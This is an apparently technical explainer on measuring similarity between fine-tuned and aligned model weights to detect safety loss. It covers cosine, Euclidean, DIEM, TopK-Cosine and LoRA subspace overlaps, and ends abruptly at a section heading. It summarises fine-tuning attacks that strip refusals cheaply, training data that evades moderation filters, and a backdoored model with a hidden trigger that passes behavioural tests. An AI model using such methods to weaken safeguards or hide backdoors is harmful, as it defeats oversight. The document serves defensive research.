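# Measuring the similarity of fine-tuned model weights across dimensions, and its use in detecting safety misalignment

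## What is compared, and why fine-tuning calls for a check

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Most developers start with a model that a large company has already trained and released, then train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can also change how the model responds to requests for help with crime, weapons or fraud. To detect harmful changes, some researchers compare the fine-tuned weights with those of a model that behaves safely, reduce the comparison to a score, and treat a bad score as a warning. But most such scores depend on the number and arrangement of the weights, as well as on how much they differ.

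### Weights, activations and adapters

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, or list of numbers. Each of the model's layers multiplies that vector by tables of weights (weight matrices) to produce the next vector. These vectors, called activations, exist only while the model runs and differ from input to input, whereas the weights stay fixed. The length of the vector passed between layers is the model's width. In a model of width 4,096, a square weight matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, and the model has many such matrices.

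During fine-tuning the developer supplies example requests with the desired answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until those answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions given to the model, uᵢ for a user's message and aᵢ for the desired answer. The formula has no term for safety, so unless the training data include refusals, it does not penalize the model for becoming less likely to refuse. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned version of a single matrix minus the original, and most methods in this field examine ΔW or something derived from it.

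Many developers avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and an inner size r of 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, or 1/256 of the full matrix. BA is still a 4096 × 4096 matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions in it, is at most 8. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used rank-16 adapters on three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters and trained only 0.24 to 0.41% of the parameters.

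An adapter file stores B and A separately, but the weight update is their product, ΔW. In the first version of the study, Paramkusham combined a safety adapter, at half strength, with an adapter for medicine, law or finance by adding B to B and A to A. Multiplying these sums gives the safety update a quarter of its strength instead of half, plus two cross terms that belong to neither adapter. The corrected version adds the products instead. Similarity scores computed on B and A separately can also mislead, because many different pairs of B and A produce the same ΔW.

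### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

A freshly pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. In work on weight checks, safety alignment mostly means the later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, using example refusals or human ratings of its answers. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) reproduced these stages on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The model's harmfulness score was 63.33% after training on 52,000 ordinary conversations, and 3.33% when about 7,700 safety examples were mixed in. They then fine-tuned this safer model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, and the score rose to 32.33%, reversing nearly half of the gain from safety training.

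This line of work began in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over Alpaca, a harmless instruction set, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. The share of fully harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Dolly, another harmless instruction set, had a slightly smaller effect. Deliberate attacks had a much larger one, with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, taking GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. Both models are long out of date, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

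Fine-tuning on harmless data also makes newer models refuse less, though the size of the effect varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and measured the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Programming data lowered it by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B, but from 78.1% to 13.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. These are single runs with one training recipe, so small differences between them mean little, but the 64-point gap between those two drops is hard to attribute to noise.

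Publicly uploaded models show smaller and more mixed changes in safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public derivatives of two small models on the Hugging Face hub. The derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the aligned model. That average includes the raw pre-trained model, which is not a fine-tune of the aligned one; the other seven lost about 3.1 points on average. One of the seven was 6 points safer than the aligned model, and the derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety. Paramkusham also found only a modest rise in harmful answers for the two safety-aligned models in that study, averaging 3.3 percentage points and reaching 10.3 for Gemma-2 2B on medical data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports mixed results for medical models,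 with a consistent safety gain for the UltraMedical family and losses for Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

So the topic of the training data and performance on the new task are both poor guides to the damage. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations, the model's score on a medical exam benchmark barely moved (52.5% to 50.6%), but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who tested only the model's medical performance would have missed the drop in refusals.

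Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can still change the weights that matter for safety. Some evidence places safe behaviour in a small set of directions in weight space. If those directions span d dimensions out of n, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, and n runs into the billions. Training updates are not random, however, and the paper argues that the curvature of the training objective can bend an update's path into the safety directions even if it starts at right angles to them. The proof relies on idealised conditions, including a starting model that is already optimal for every safety skill, so I would not use it to predict what will happen to any particular model, but it does mean we can't assume that unrelated training will miss the safety-relevant weights.

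### How researchers measure the damage

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 20 of 200 harmful requests, its ASR is 10%. When there are thousands of replies, software is needed to classify which ones are refusals.

Keyword matching is a fast but brittle way to score refusals. Paramkusham gave each model 200 HarmBench requests and counted a reply as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained any of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". An early version of the scoring treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters, so it missed refusals. This inflated the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.2 1B several-fold and falsely suggested that its safety had collapsed.

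The alternative is a second language model as judge. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy, the harmful request, the reply and a scoring guide, and asked for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. A reply that declines gets 1. A reply that engages with the request without proper caution, but is not glaringly inappropriate, gets 3, and one that carries out the request in full gets 5. They report the average score and also the harmfulness rate, the share of replies that score 5. (Their percentages for Alpaca and for the ten-example attack are harmfulness rates; the average score of GPT-3.5 after Alpaca rose from 1.29 to 2.47.)

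Keyword matching and the judge agree more on the direction of change than on the share of replies that are harmful. For the same GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, keyword matching flagged 44.6% of replies and the judge flagged 31.8%. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote one saying there was no such link. Keyword matching counted this as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. Another reply explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight, but keyword matching counted it as safe because it contained the word "illegal".

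The choice of requests matters at least as much. In Seth and colleagues' study, a medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. This makes a weight score harder to validate, because the same score could closely match the model's results on one benchmark and not the other.

### Three problems under one name

"Different dimensions" refers to three separate obstacles in this literature, and a cure for one usually leaves the others in place.

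"Across dimensions" sometimes refers to the number of entries in a matrix. To compare two matrices, a researcher can flatten each into a vector and compute the distance between the vectors. If every entry differs by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 4.096 for a pair of 4096 × 4096 matrices but 2.048 for a pair of 2048 × 2048 matrices. A single cut-off for "too far" would treat the two pairs differently for no good reason, since the change per weight is identical. The problem arises even within one model, because its layers contain matrices of several sizes.

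In other papers, the difficulty is that the weights being compared differ in rank or shape. Two LoRA adapters for the same matrix, one of rank 8 and one of rank 16, have factors of different sizes, so we cannot subtract one B from the other. Their products BA have the same shape, but the rank-16 update has twice as many directions available, so it may overlap more with a given reference by chance.

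A difference in width is the hardest obstacle to comparing weights directly. The entries of a model of width 2,048 have no natural pairing with those of a model of width 4,096, and padding the smaller matrix with zeros does not create one. Researchers usually compare such models' activations on the same inputs instead, using measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).

### The five choices in a weight-based check

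Whoever designs a weight-based check has to settle five things, and papers that seem to disagree have often just settled them differently.

1. The object to compare. This can be the whole model as one vector, a single matrix, the update ΔW, or only the strongest directions within ΔW. SPLoRA, a method that removes suspect LoRA layers, scores each layer separately.
2. The aligned reference, meaning whatever stands for safe behaviour. The simplest candidate is the aligned model as it was before fine-tuning. Another is a difference, the weights of an aligned model minus those of its base. "Base" needs care here. For many researchers it means a raw pre-trained model, but in SafeTune it is an instruction-tuned model that already refuses, and the aligned model is a copy with further preference training. The two subtractions have the same form and isolate different things.
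3. The measure, which turns object and reference into a number. It may be a distance, an angle, or the share of an update that lies within some set of directions. The three dimension problems enter at this point.
4. The threshold at which the number becomes a flag. Seth and colleagues ran SafeMerge, a repair method that blends layers according to how well they align with a safety subspace, at a threshold of 0.95 on their medical model. They had calibrated that value for the case in hand, and nothing guarantees that it suits another model.
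5. The behavioural test that shows whether flagged models really are less safe. This is normally an ASR or a harmfulness score.

The last two choices limit a common claim among supporters of weight checks, that their methods need no harmful prompts. Even if running the check needs none, setting a meaningful threshold requires them at least once, and probably again for each new family of models.

### Who can run one, and why they might want to

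Comparing weights requires access to them. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, as does a company that trains its own. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024), a customer who fine-tunes a closed model uploads data through an interface and has no access to the parameters. Only the provider could check such a model by comparing weights.

Weight comparison is well suited to an organisation that has downloaded someone else's fine-tune. Han and Takahashi describe an organisation in this position, which has neither the original training recipe nor the budget to repeat the safety training, but must decide whether to ship the model, withhold it or patch it. If it has a suitable reference model, it can compare the weights without the training data, a set of harmful prompts or any generated text.

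Even if the training data were available, screening them would not reliably show whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety, and a filter for toxic content would not flag such examples. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that contained no toxic language but taught the model to obey every instruction. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, yet fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them raised its share of fully harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

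Behavioural tests can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 with a backdoor triggered by three hidden words. On plain harmful requests, its harmfulness rate was a nearly normal 4.2%, but the rate rose to 63.3% when the trigger was appended. A tester who did not know the trigger would pass this model. Comparing weights does not require guessing the trigger, but it helps only if planting the backdoor also changes the similarity score.

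## How cosine similarity and Euclidean distance change with the number of entries

After flattening two weight matrices, or two weight updates, into vectors, researchers usually compare them by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors a and b and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a flattened matrix, this is the matrix's Frobenius norm. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To judge whether a score such as 0.006 is large, we need to know the typical score for two unrelated vectors, which depends on the number of entries, n.

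### The chance level of cosine similarity

If two random vectors are independent and their entries are as likely to be positive as negative, each product aᵢbᵢ is as likely to raise the dot product as to lower it, so the average cosine similarity is 0. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses this average as a baseline.

*Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons* (Tessari, Yao and Hogan, 2024) gives a short proof of the cosine's spread around 0. Rescale both vectors to length 1, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The squared entries of each vector then add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/n. The cosine is now Σ aᵢbᵢ. When it is squared, the cross terms, which mix different entries, average zero. The other n terms have the form aᵢ²bᵢ² and average 1/n × 1/n each, so together they average 1/n. This is the variance of the cosine, so the standard deviation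 is 1/√n. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) gets the same result from a weaker assumption, that reordering the entries or flipping their signs doesn't change the distribution.

The exact distribution is also known. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the density at a cosine of z as proportional to (1 − z²)^((n−3)/2), which for large n is a very narrow bell curve around 0. The same score can therefore be unremarkable for a small object and far outside the chance range for a large one:

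| Object | Entries (n) | Chance standard deviation | A cosine of 0.006 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of a rank-8 LoRA adapter, 4096 × 8 | 32,768 | 0.0055 | 1.1 |
| 2048 × 2048 matrix | 4,194,304 | 0.00049 | 12.3 |
| 4096 × 4096 matrix | 16,777,216 | 0.00024 | 24.6 |

Multiplying a cosine by √n converts it into standard deviations from chance, which corrects for the number of entries under these assumptions. (Overlaps between subspaces and similarities between activations have different chance levels.)

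As n grows, the cosine of unrelated vectors moves closer to 0, but a real similarity does not shrink. If b is a copy of a plus independent noise of the same length, their cosine is about 0.71 whether the vectors have a thousand entries or a billion. Dilution can lower the cosine, though. If two vectors agree perfectly on the entries that hold 1% of each one's squared length and are unrelated everywhere else, their cosine will be about 0.01, however important those entries are.

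### Why the chance range is wider for real weights

The 1/√n formula assumes that random vectors vary equally in every direction. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, worked out what happens when they don't. Let σᵢ² be the variance along the i-th of n independent directions. For vectors that average zero, the variance of the cosine is then approximately

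Σ σᵢ⁴ / (Σ σᵢ²)²

When all the σᵢ² are equal, this formula reduces to 1/n. Any inequality makes it larger, so 1/√n is the smallest possible chance standard deviation. The formula's reciprocal can be read as an effective number of directions. If a 4096 × 4096 update had 111,000 effective directions instead of 16.8 million, the chance standard deviation would be 0.003, and a cosine of 0.006 would be two standard deviations from 0. With 1,000 effective directions, the same cosine would be a fifth of a standard deviation from 0.

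Weight updates are likely to be uneven in this way. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products, each between the activations entering the layer and an error signal propagated back from the output. If the activations are large in a few directions, the update will be large in those directions too, regardless of what the model is being trained to do.

The variance in language-model vectors can be spread very unevenly across dimensions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the vectors that 19 models produce for whole sentences. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a single coordinate held 41% of the variance, and the vectors effectively used about two of their 768 dimensions. These results are for sentence vectors, so they don't establish the effective number of directions in a weight update, but they make the equal-variance assumption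 hard to defend.

A separate problem is that a shared nonzero mean raises the average cosine between random vectors. Smith and colleagues approximate this average as Σμᵢ² / (Σμᵢ² + Σσᵢ²), where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of entry i. For entries spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so the approximation gives 0.75, which Tessari and colleagues also found by simulation. In GPT-2, pairs of randomly chosen sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Similarly, if fine-tuning moves a given model in some common direction regardless of the data, two of its fine-tunes will have a cosine above 0 even when their training data are unrelated.

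It is safer to measure the chance level. A developer could fine-tune the same model on several unrelated harmless datasets, score each update against the aligned reference, and use the spread of those scores as the range that a meaningful score must exceed. This takes several training runs, but they are worthwhile because even a score 25 standard deviations from a null that assumes independent entries is weak evidence about safety.

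### Why Euclidean distance grows while its spread stays constant

Euclidean distance is d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². Each entry adds a non-negative term to the sum, so for random vectors the sum grows in proportion to the number of entries, n, and the distance grows in proportion to √n.

The Euclidean distance d grows as √n, but its variance approaches a constant. Random fluctuations in the sum of squared differences also grow as √n. Because a fluctuation of size δ in that sum changes d by only about δ/(2d), the growth in δ and d cancels. For independent entries uniformly distributed between a minimum vm and a maximum vM, the variance approaches 7/120, or about 0.058, times (vM − vm)².

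Tessari and colleagues saw both effects when they simulated random vectors with between 2 and 102 entries. The typical Euclidean distance kept rising, while the spread of distances hardly changed. From about seven entries upward, they could not distinguish the distribution of distances from a normal curve. By contrast, the variance of Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences without taking a square root, keeps growing with n.

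### How DIEM removes the growth

Only the centre of the distribution of Euclidean distances moves as the number of entries changes, so subtracting it from each distance should make random pairs comparable at every size. Tessari and colleagues built their Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric (DIEM) on this idea.

They begin with the expected distance between two random vectors whose entries are independent and uniform between vm and vM. Each entry has variance (vM − vm)²/12, so the difference between two of them has variance (vM − vm)²/6, and the squared distance averages n(vM − vm)²/6. The average of a square root can't exceed the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), which gives

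E[d] ≤ √(n/6) (vM − vm)

In their simulations this upper bound was practically indistinguishable from the median distance for every n above 2. They subtract the expected distance from the observed one, divide by the variance σ² of the distance, and multiply by the range so that the units cancel:

DIEM = (vM − vm)/σ² × (d − E[d])

Random pairs have an average DIEM score of 0, pairs closer than random score below 0, and pairs further apart score above 0. DIEM divides by the variance instead of the more usual standard deviation, so the scores of random pairs have a standard deviation of about 4.1 rather than 1. Dividing a DIEM score by 4.1 converts it to a number of standard deviations.

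Tessari and colleagues give a worked example with 12 entries between 0 and 1. The expected distance is at most √(12/6) = 1.414, the largest possible distance is √12 = 3.464, and the variance is about 0.06. These values give a score of −1.414/0.06 = −23.6 for identical vectors and (3.464 − 1.414)/0.06 = 34.2 for the most distant pair. They report −23.35 and 34.61, which imply an expected distance of about 1.396 and a variance of 0.0598. The small differences therefore come from rounding and from the true expectation being slightly below the bound.

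### The sentence-embedding study

To show what DIEM adds, Tessari and colleagues compared it with cosine similarity on sentence embeddings. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that represents the meaning of each sentence as a vector of 384 numbers, and 8,628 sentence pairs of varying similarity from a public benchmark. The most common cosine among these pairs was about 0.8. When they made all 74,442,384 possible comparisons, the most common cosine fell to 0, whereas the most common DIEM score moved only from about −120 to about −100.

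They regard cosine similarity's fall to 0 as a serious weakness, because it makes the full set look like random vectors. But DIEM placed the full set far from its random baseline, and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

But a similarity of 0 may well be correct, because nearly all the comparisons are between sentences on unrelated subjects. There are 8,628 squared comparisons, the number that results from comparing every first sentence with every second one, so only about one in 8,628 involves an original pair. A measure that scores matched sentences at 0.8 and unrelated ones near 0 is distinguishing them as it should.

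The distribution of embedding entries can explain DIEM's distance from its baseline without any shared meaning. The baseline assumes that entries are spread evenly over their whole range, but embedding entries usually cluster around zero, with only a few near the extremes. Suppose the entries were random draws from a normal distribution, with the largest and smallest ten standard deviations apart, roughly what several million draws would produce. With n = 384, the typical distance would be 2.8 times the range, compared with 8 times under the uniform model, and the DIEM score would be about −90. The same test for randomness would therefore reject meaningless vectors by more than 20 standard deviations, and their score would be close to the −100 that Tessari and colleagues observed.

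The two measures also seem to carry much the same information here. Reversing the DIEM formula converts DIEM values of −120 and −100 into distances of about 1.0 and 2.2 times the range, a ratio of 0.46. For vectors of equal length, cosines of 0.8 and 0 correspond to distances in a ratio of 0.45. These are rough readings from histogram peaks, but they suggest that DIEM mostly expressed the cosine similarities on a different scale.

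A better test is to compare how closely each measure agrees with human judgements, as Parupudi did for plain Euclidean distance. The study compared 19 measures on 19 embedding models and seven datasets with human labels, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the labels. Euclidean distance scored 0.0002 lower than cosine on the ten models whose vectors spread out evenly, a group that includes all-MiniLM-L6, and 0.006 lower on the other nine. With n and the range fixed, DIEM only shifts and rescales Euclidean distance, so it ranks pairs in the same order and would have the same rank correlation. Any advantage DIEM has must therefore come from comparisons between vectors of different sizes, which the study does not include because all its vectors have 384 entries.

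Cosine has other weaknesses. In the nine models with a few dominant directions, Parupudi found that the best alternative measures, which use ranks or absolute differences, beat cosine by an average of 0.055. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) criticizes cosine for reaching 1 only when two vectors are exactly proportional. Ai proposes a measure that reaches 1 whenever the entries of both vectors have the same rank order, and reports that it agrees with human ratings more closely than cosine does across 11 embedding models. Both studies concern sentence embeddings, so we don't yet know whether either result holds for weights.

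### What happens when DIEM meets weight matrices

DIEM equalises the scores of random pairs across different numbers of entries, n, but its scores for nearly identical pairs, such as a fine-tuned matrix and its original, still depend heavily on n. Tessari and colleagues acknowledge that DIEM's minimum and maximum change with n. The change is large for weight matrices. Two identical 4096 × 4096 matrices score about −28,700, and two identical 2048 × 2048 matrices score about −14,300.

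In the earlier example, every weight differs by 0.001, and the distances are 4.096 and 2.048 for the two sizes. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, the DIEM scores are about −28,300 and −14,200. The larger pair's score is still about twice as far below zero, so a single cut-off would fail as it did for raw distance. Dividing the distance by √n works much better here because it gives the root-mean-square change per weight, which is 0.001 for both pairs.

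Of the two corrections, the root-mean-square change measures how far a typical weight moved, while DIEM measures how unlikely the distance would be if the two matrices were unrelated. The same degree of closeness is less likely to occur by chance when the matrices have more entries. DIEM's comparison with unrelated matrices makes sense for two models with separate histories, but a fine-tune and its parent are already known to be related.

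The range is also a problem because it depends only on the two most extreme values. If both 4096 × 4096 matrices in the example also contained one weight of 0.3, the range would double from 0.2 to 0.4 and the DIEM score would fall by about 175 points, or more than 40 standard deviations, even though the distance would stay the same. The formula also assumes that entries are independent, which is as doubtful for weights here as it was for cosine. E-DIEM, a later variant for LoRA layers, replaces the theoretical baseline with the centre and spread of the observed distances.

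Tessari and colleagues also warn against using DIEM on vectors rescaled to length 1. The distance between two such vectors can't exceed 2, and for random pairs it settles near √2 as n grows, so DIEM has no growth to remove. The spread of these distances also shrinks with n, as the spread of cosine does. This rules DIEM out for any check that rescales the updates to equal length to compare only their directions.

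### Comparing only the entries that alignment changed

Another way to handle large n is to compare fewer entries. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* while investigating why some harmless training examples damage safety more than others. They suspected that the most damaging examples push an aligned model back towards its pre-trained state. To test this, they computed the gradient of the training loss for each of 500 examples from the harmless instruction set Dolly and compared it with a "reversion direction", the pre-trained weights minus the aligned weights.

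Over all the parameters, the cosine between the gradient and the reversion direction was only about 0.006. Dilution is more likely than concentration to explain this small value, if the two vectors agree in a few places and are unrelated elsewhere. Bach and colleagues attribute it to concentration, arguing that vectors this long look nearly perpendicular whatever their true relation, but concentration affects only the unrelated part of two vectors. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine between vectors with independent entries has a standard deviation of 0.000026, and 0.006 is more than 200 times that.

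Their measure, TopK-Cosine, deals with dilution directly:

1. Choose a part of the model, such as one weight matrix.
2. Find the k entries that alignment training changed most, meaning those with the largest absolute values in the reversion direction. Bach and colleagues set k to 1,000.
3. Compute the ordinary cosine over those k entries and ignore the rest.

The paper tested TopK-Cosine on the attention value projection matrix in the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model. It names the 7-billion-parameter version in the main text but the 1.5-billion one in the appendix. When TopK-Cosine replaced the full cosine, the average score rose from 0.029 to 0.119 for the fifth of examples with the largest gradients and from 0.027 to 0.104 for the middle fifth. The correlation between an example's gradient size and its score was 0.50 with the full cosine and 0.41 with TopK-Cosine, so selecting entries raised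 the scores but did not make them more informative about gradient size.

Selection also increases how much cosine similarity varies by chance. For unrelated vectors with 1,000 entries, the standard deviation is 1/√1000, or 0.032. The full matrix in the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 256 × 1,536 = 393,216 entries, which gives 0.0016. For a single gradient, a full cosine of 0.029 would lie 18 standard deviations from zero, while a TopK-Cosine of 0.119 would lie fewer than four, because the standard deviation increases twentyfold and the score only fourfold. The full cosine would therefore be stronger evidence despite being smaller, although correlated entries would alter both figures.

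Fixing k at 1,000 has one advantage for comparisons across sizes, because the noise level for independent entries is 0.032 for every matrix. However, 1,000 entries make up 0.25% of the Qwen matrix and only 0.006% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, so equal scores may describe very different shares of the change.

The cosine similarity expected by chance also depends on how the entries are selected. Bach and colleagues choose entries by looking only at the reversion direction, so an unrelated gradient still has an average cosine similarity of 0 with it. If they had chosen the entries where the gradient and the reversion direction agreed best, even two random vectors would have had a cosine similarity well above 0.

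The results are weak evidence about safety. In the middle layers of both models Bach and colleagues tested, TopK-Cosine showed no relation to gradient size. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the value projection's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with gradient size, but their averages were slightly negative (−0.029 for large gradients and −0.033 for medium ones). The feed-forward block, which Bach and colleagues emphasise, had positive averages of 0.104 and 0.102 but a correlation of only 0.18. Training moves weights against the gradient, so under their definition of the directions, a positive score means a step away from the pre-trained weights, which is the opposite of their interpretation. They call the analysis preliminary, and the training method they propose uses only the size of each gradient, not its direction.

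## Comparing LoRA updates of different rank

LoRA adapters of different rank have factors of different sizes, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance cannot compare those factors directly. Even when the ranks match, scores computed on the factors are unreliable.

### Why the factors are not unique

Let R be any r × r matrix that has an inverse. Then

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The new factors have the same shapes as the old ones and different entries, yet they give exactly the same weight update. There are infinitely many choices of R, so *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) defines a LoRA update as a whole class of factor pairs instead of a single pair.

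The similarity score between the old and new B depends on R, even though the two models are identical. If R reverses the sign of every entry in B, the cosine is −1. If R multiplies every entry by 10, the cosine is 1 but the Euclidean distance is nine times the Frobenius norm of the old B. If B has eight perpendicular columns of equal length and R rotates them at random, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/8.

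Scores for individual columns have the same weakness. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that deleting one column of B and the matching row of A can change the update by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on which factorisation the adapter uses.

Two A matrices may also be highly similar only because two developers used the same random seed, since A starts from random values and often stays close to them during training. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation. When both runs started from the same A, the trained A matrices were highly similar despite the different tasks. When the starting values differed, the A matrices had little in common even for the same task, while the B matrices were more alike.

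### Comparing the products

The products BA do not depend on R and have the same shape at any rank, so the cosine between them is well defined. Computing it does not require building the two large matrices. For ranks 8 and 64, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ are both 8 × 64, and the sum of their entrywise products is the dot product of the two updates.

Two adapters that learned the same thing can still have a cosine close to 0. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero. If A hardly changes during training, the update can respond only to the r input directions (out of d_in) that A selects, and two independently drawn A matrices select different directions. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mostly Reading* that two such adapters would have a cosine of only about r/d_in even if they received identical gradients, which is 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs. For unequal ranks, the same reasoning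 gives √(r₁r₂)/d_in, or 0.0055 for ranks 8 and 64.

Pulici and colleagues trained 150 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for a different Wikipedia article. The cosine similarity averaged 0.0066 over all 11,175 pairs and never exceeded 0.013. The average is nearly four times their reference value of 0.0018. They attribute the difference to the A matrices drifting towards shared input directions. Without the reference value, a developer could easily conclude from the 0.0066 average that the adapters had nothing in common.

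The output side of the update depends less on the starting values. In the first steps of training, each column of B is a combination of the gradient's columns, so it tends to lie along the gradient's strongest output directions whatever the initial A. This would explain why Ban and Ji found more similarity in B, and it is a reason to compare the directions that two updates span as well as their entries.

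### Singular vectors and principal angles

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits an update of rank r into r simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

For piece i, the layer takes the part of its input that lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to its output along the direction uᵢ. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. By convention, the pieces are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest.

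The decomposition depends only on the product BA, so changing R does not change it, apart from trivial sign flips and ties. *W2T* (2026) uses it as a standard form for adapters and computes it efficiently from the factors. QR decomposition first factors B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Then only the r × r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ needs to be decomposed.

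The r output directions span a subspace, just as two directions span a plane. To compare a k-dimensional subspace with an l-dimensional one:

1. Put the k output directions of one update side by side as the columns of a matrix U₁, and the l output directions of the other as the columns of U₂. Both matrices have d rows, where d is the number of outputs.
2. Compute U₁ᵀU₂, a k × l table of the cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other.
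3. Take the singular values of that table. There are min(k, l) of them, and each is the cosine of a principal angle.

The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any line in one and any line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, the floor and a wall of a room meet at a right angle and share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

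Researchers have defined many distances using these angles. Ye and Lim (2014) list nine in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*. They also cite a theorem that, for subspaces of equal dimension, any distance that stays the same when the whole space is rotated must be a function of the principal angles. The best known of these distances is the Grassmann distance, the square root of the sum of the squared angles. *EfficientXpert* (2025) used it on rank-8 adapters and found larger distances between legal and health adapters than between adapters from the same field.

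### The normalised overlap

For adapters of different rank, the usual score is

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F / min(k, l)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, so the overlap is the average squared cosine. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger. For the floor and the wall, the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

*LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021), the paper that introduced LoRA, used this score to compare rank-8 and rank-64 adapters trained on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. It compared the strongest directions of the adapters' A matrices in the 48th of 96 layers. The adapters shared a one-dimensional subspace with an overlap above 0.5, but most other directions did not match. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also shared some directions, whereas two random matrices shared none.

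Hu and colleagues concluded that the top directions were the useful ones and that the others might be mostly noise. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. On a task of turning questions into database queries, adapters for the query and value matrices scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and its choice of "the strongest directions of A" depends on the factorisation, because changing R changes how directions are ranked within A, though not the set of directions A spans. Taking the SVD of BA avoids this problem.

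Ban and Ji found that separately initialised A matrices have little in common on average, but this does not rule out a strong match in one direction. If two rank-8 subspaces share a single direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their average overlap is only 1/8.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to full weight updates from five Llama and Qwen models. For each update, they keep the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of its squared length, so the two subspaces being compared usually differ in dimension. Updates from harmful data and from safety training were never the most similar pair, which is part of their argument against a separate safety subspace.

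### How much overlap chance produces

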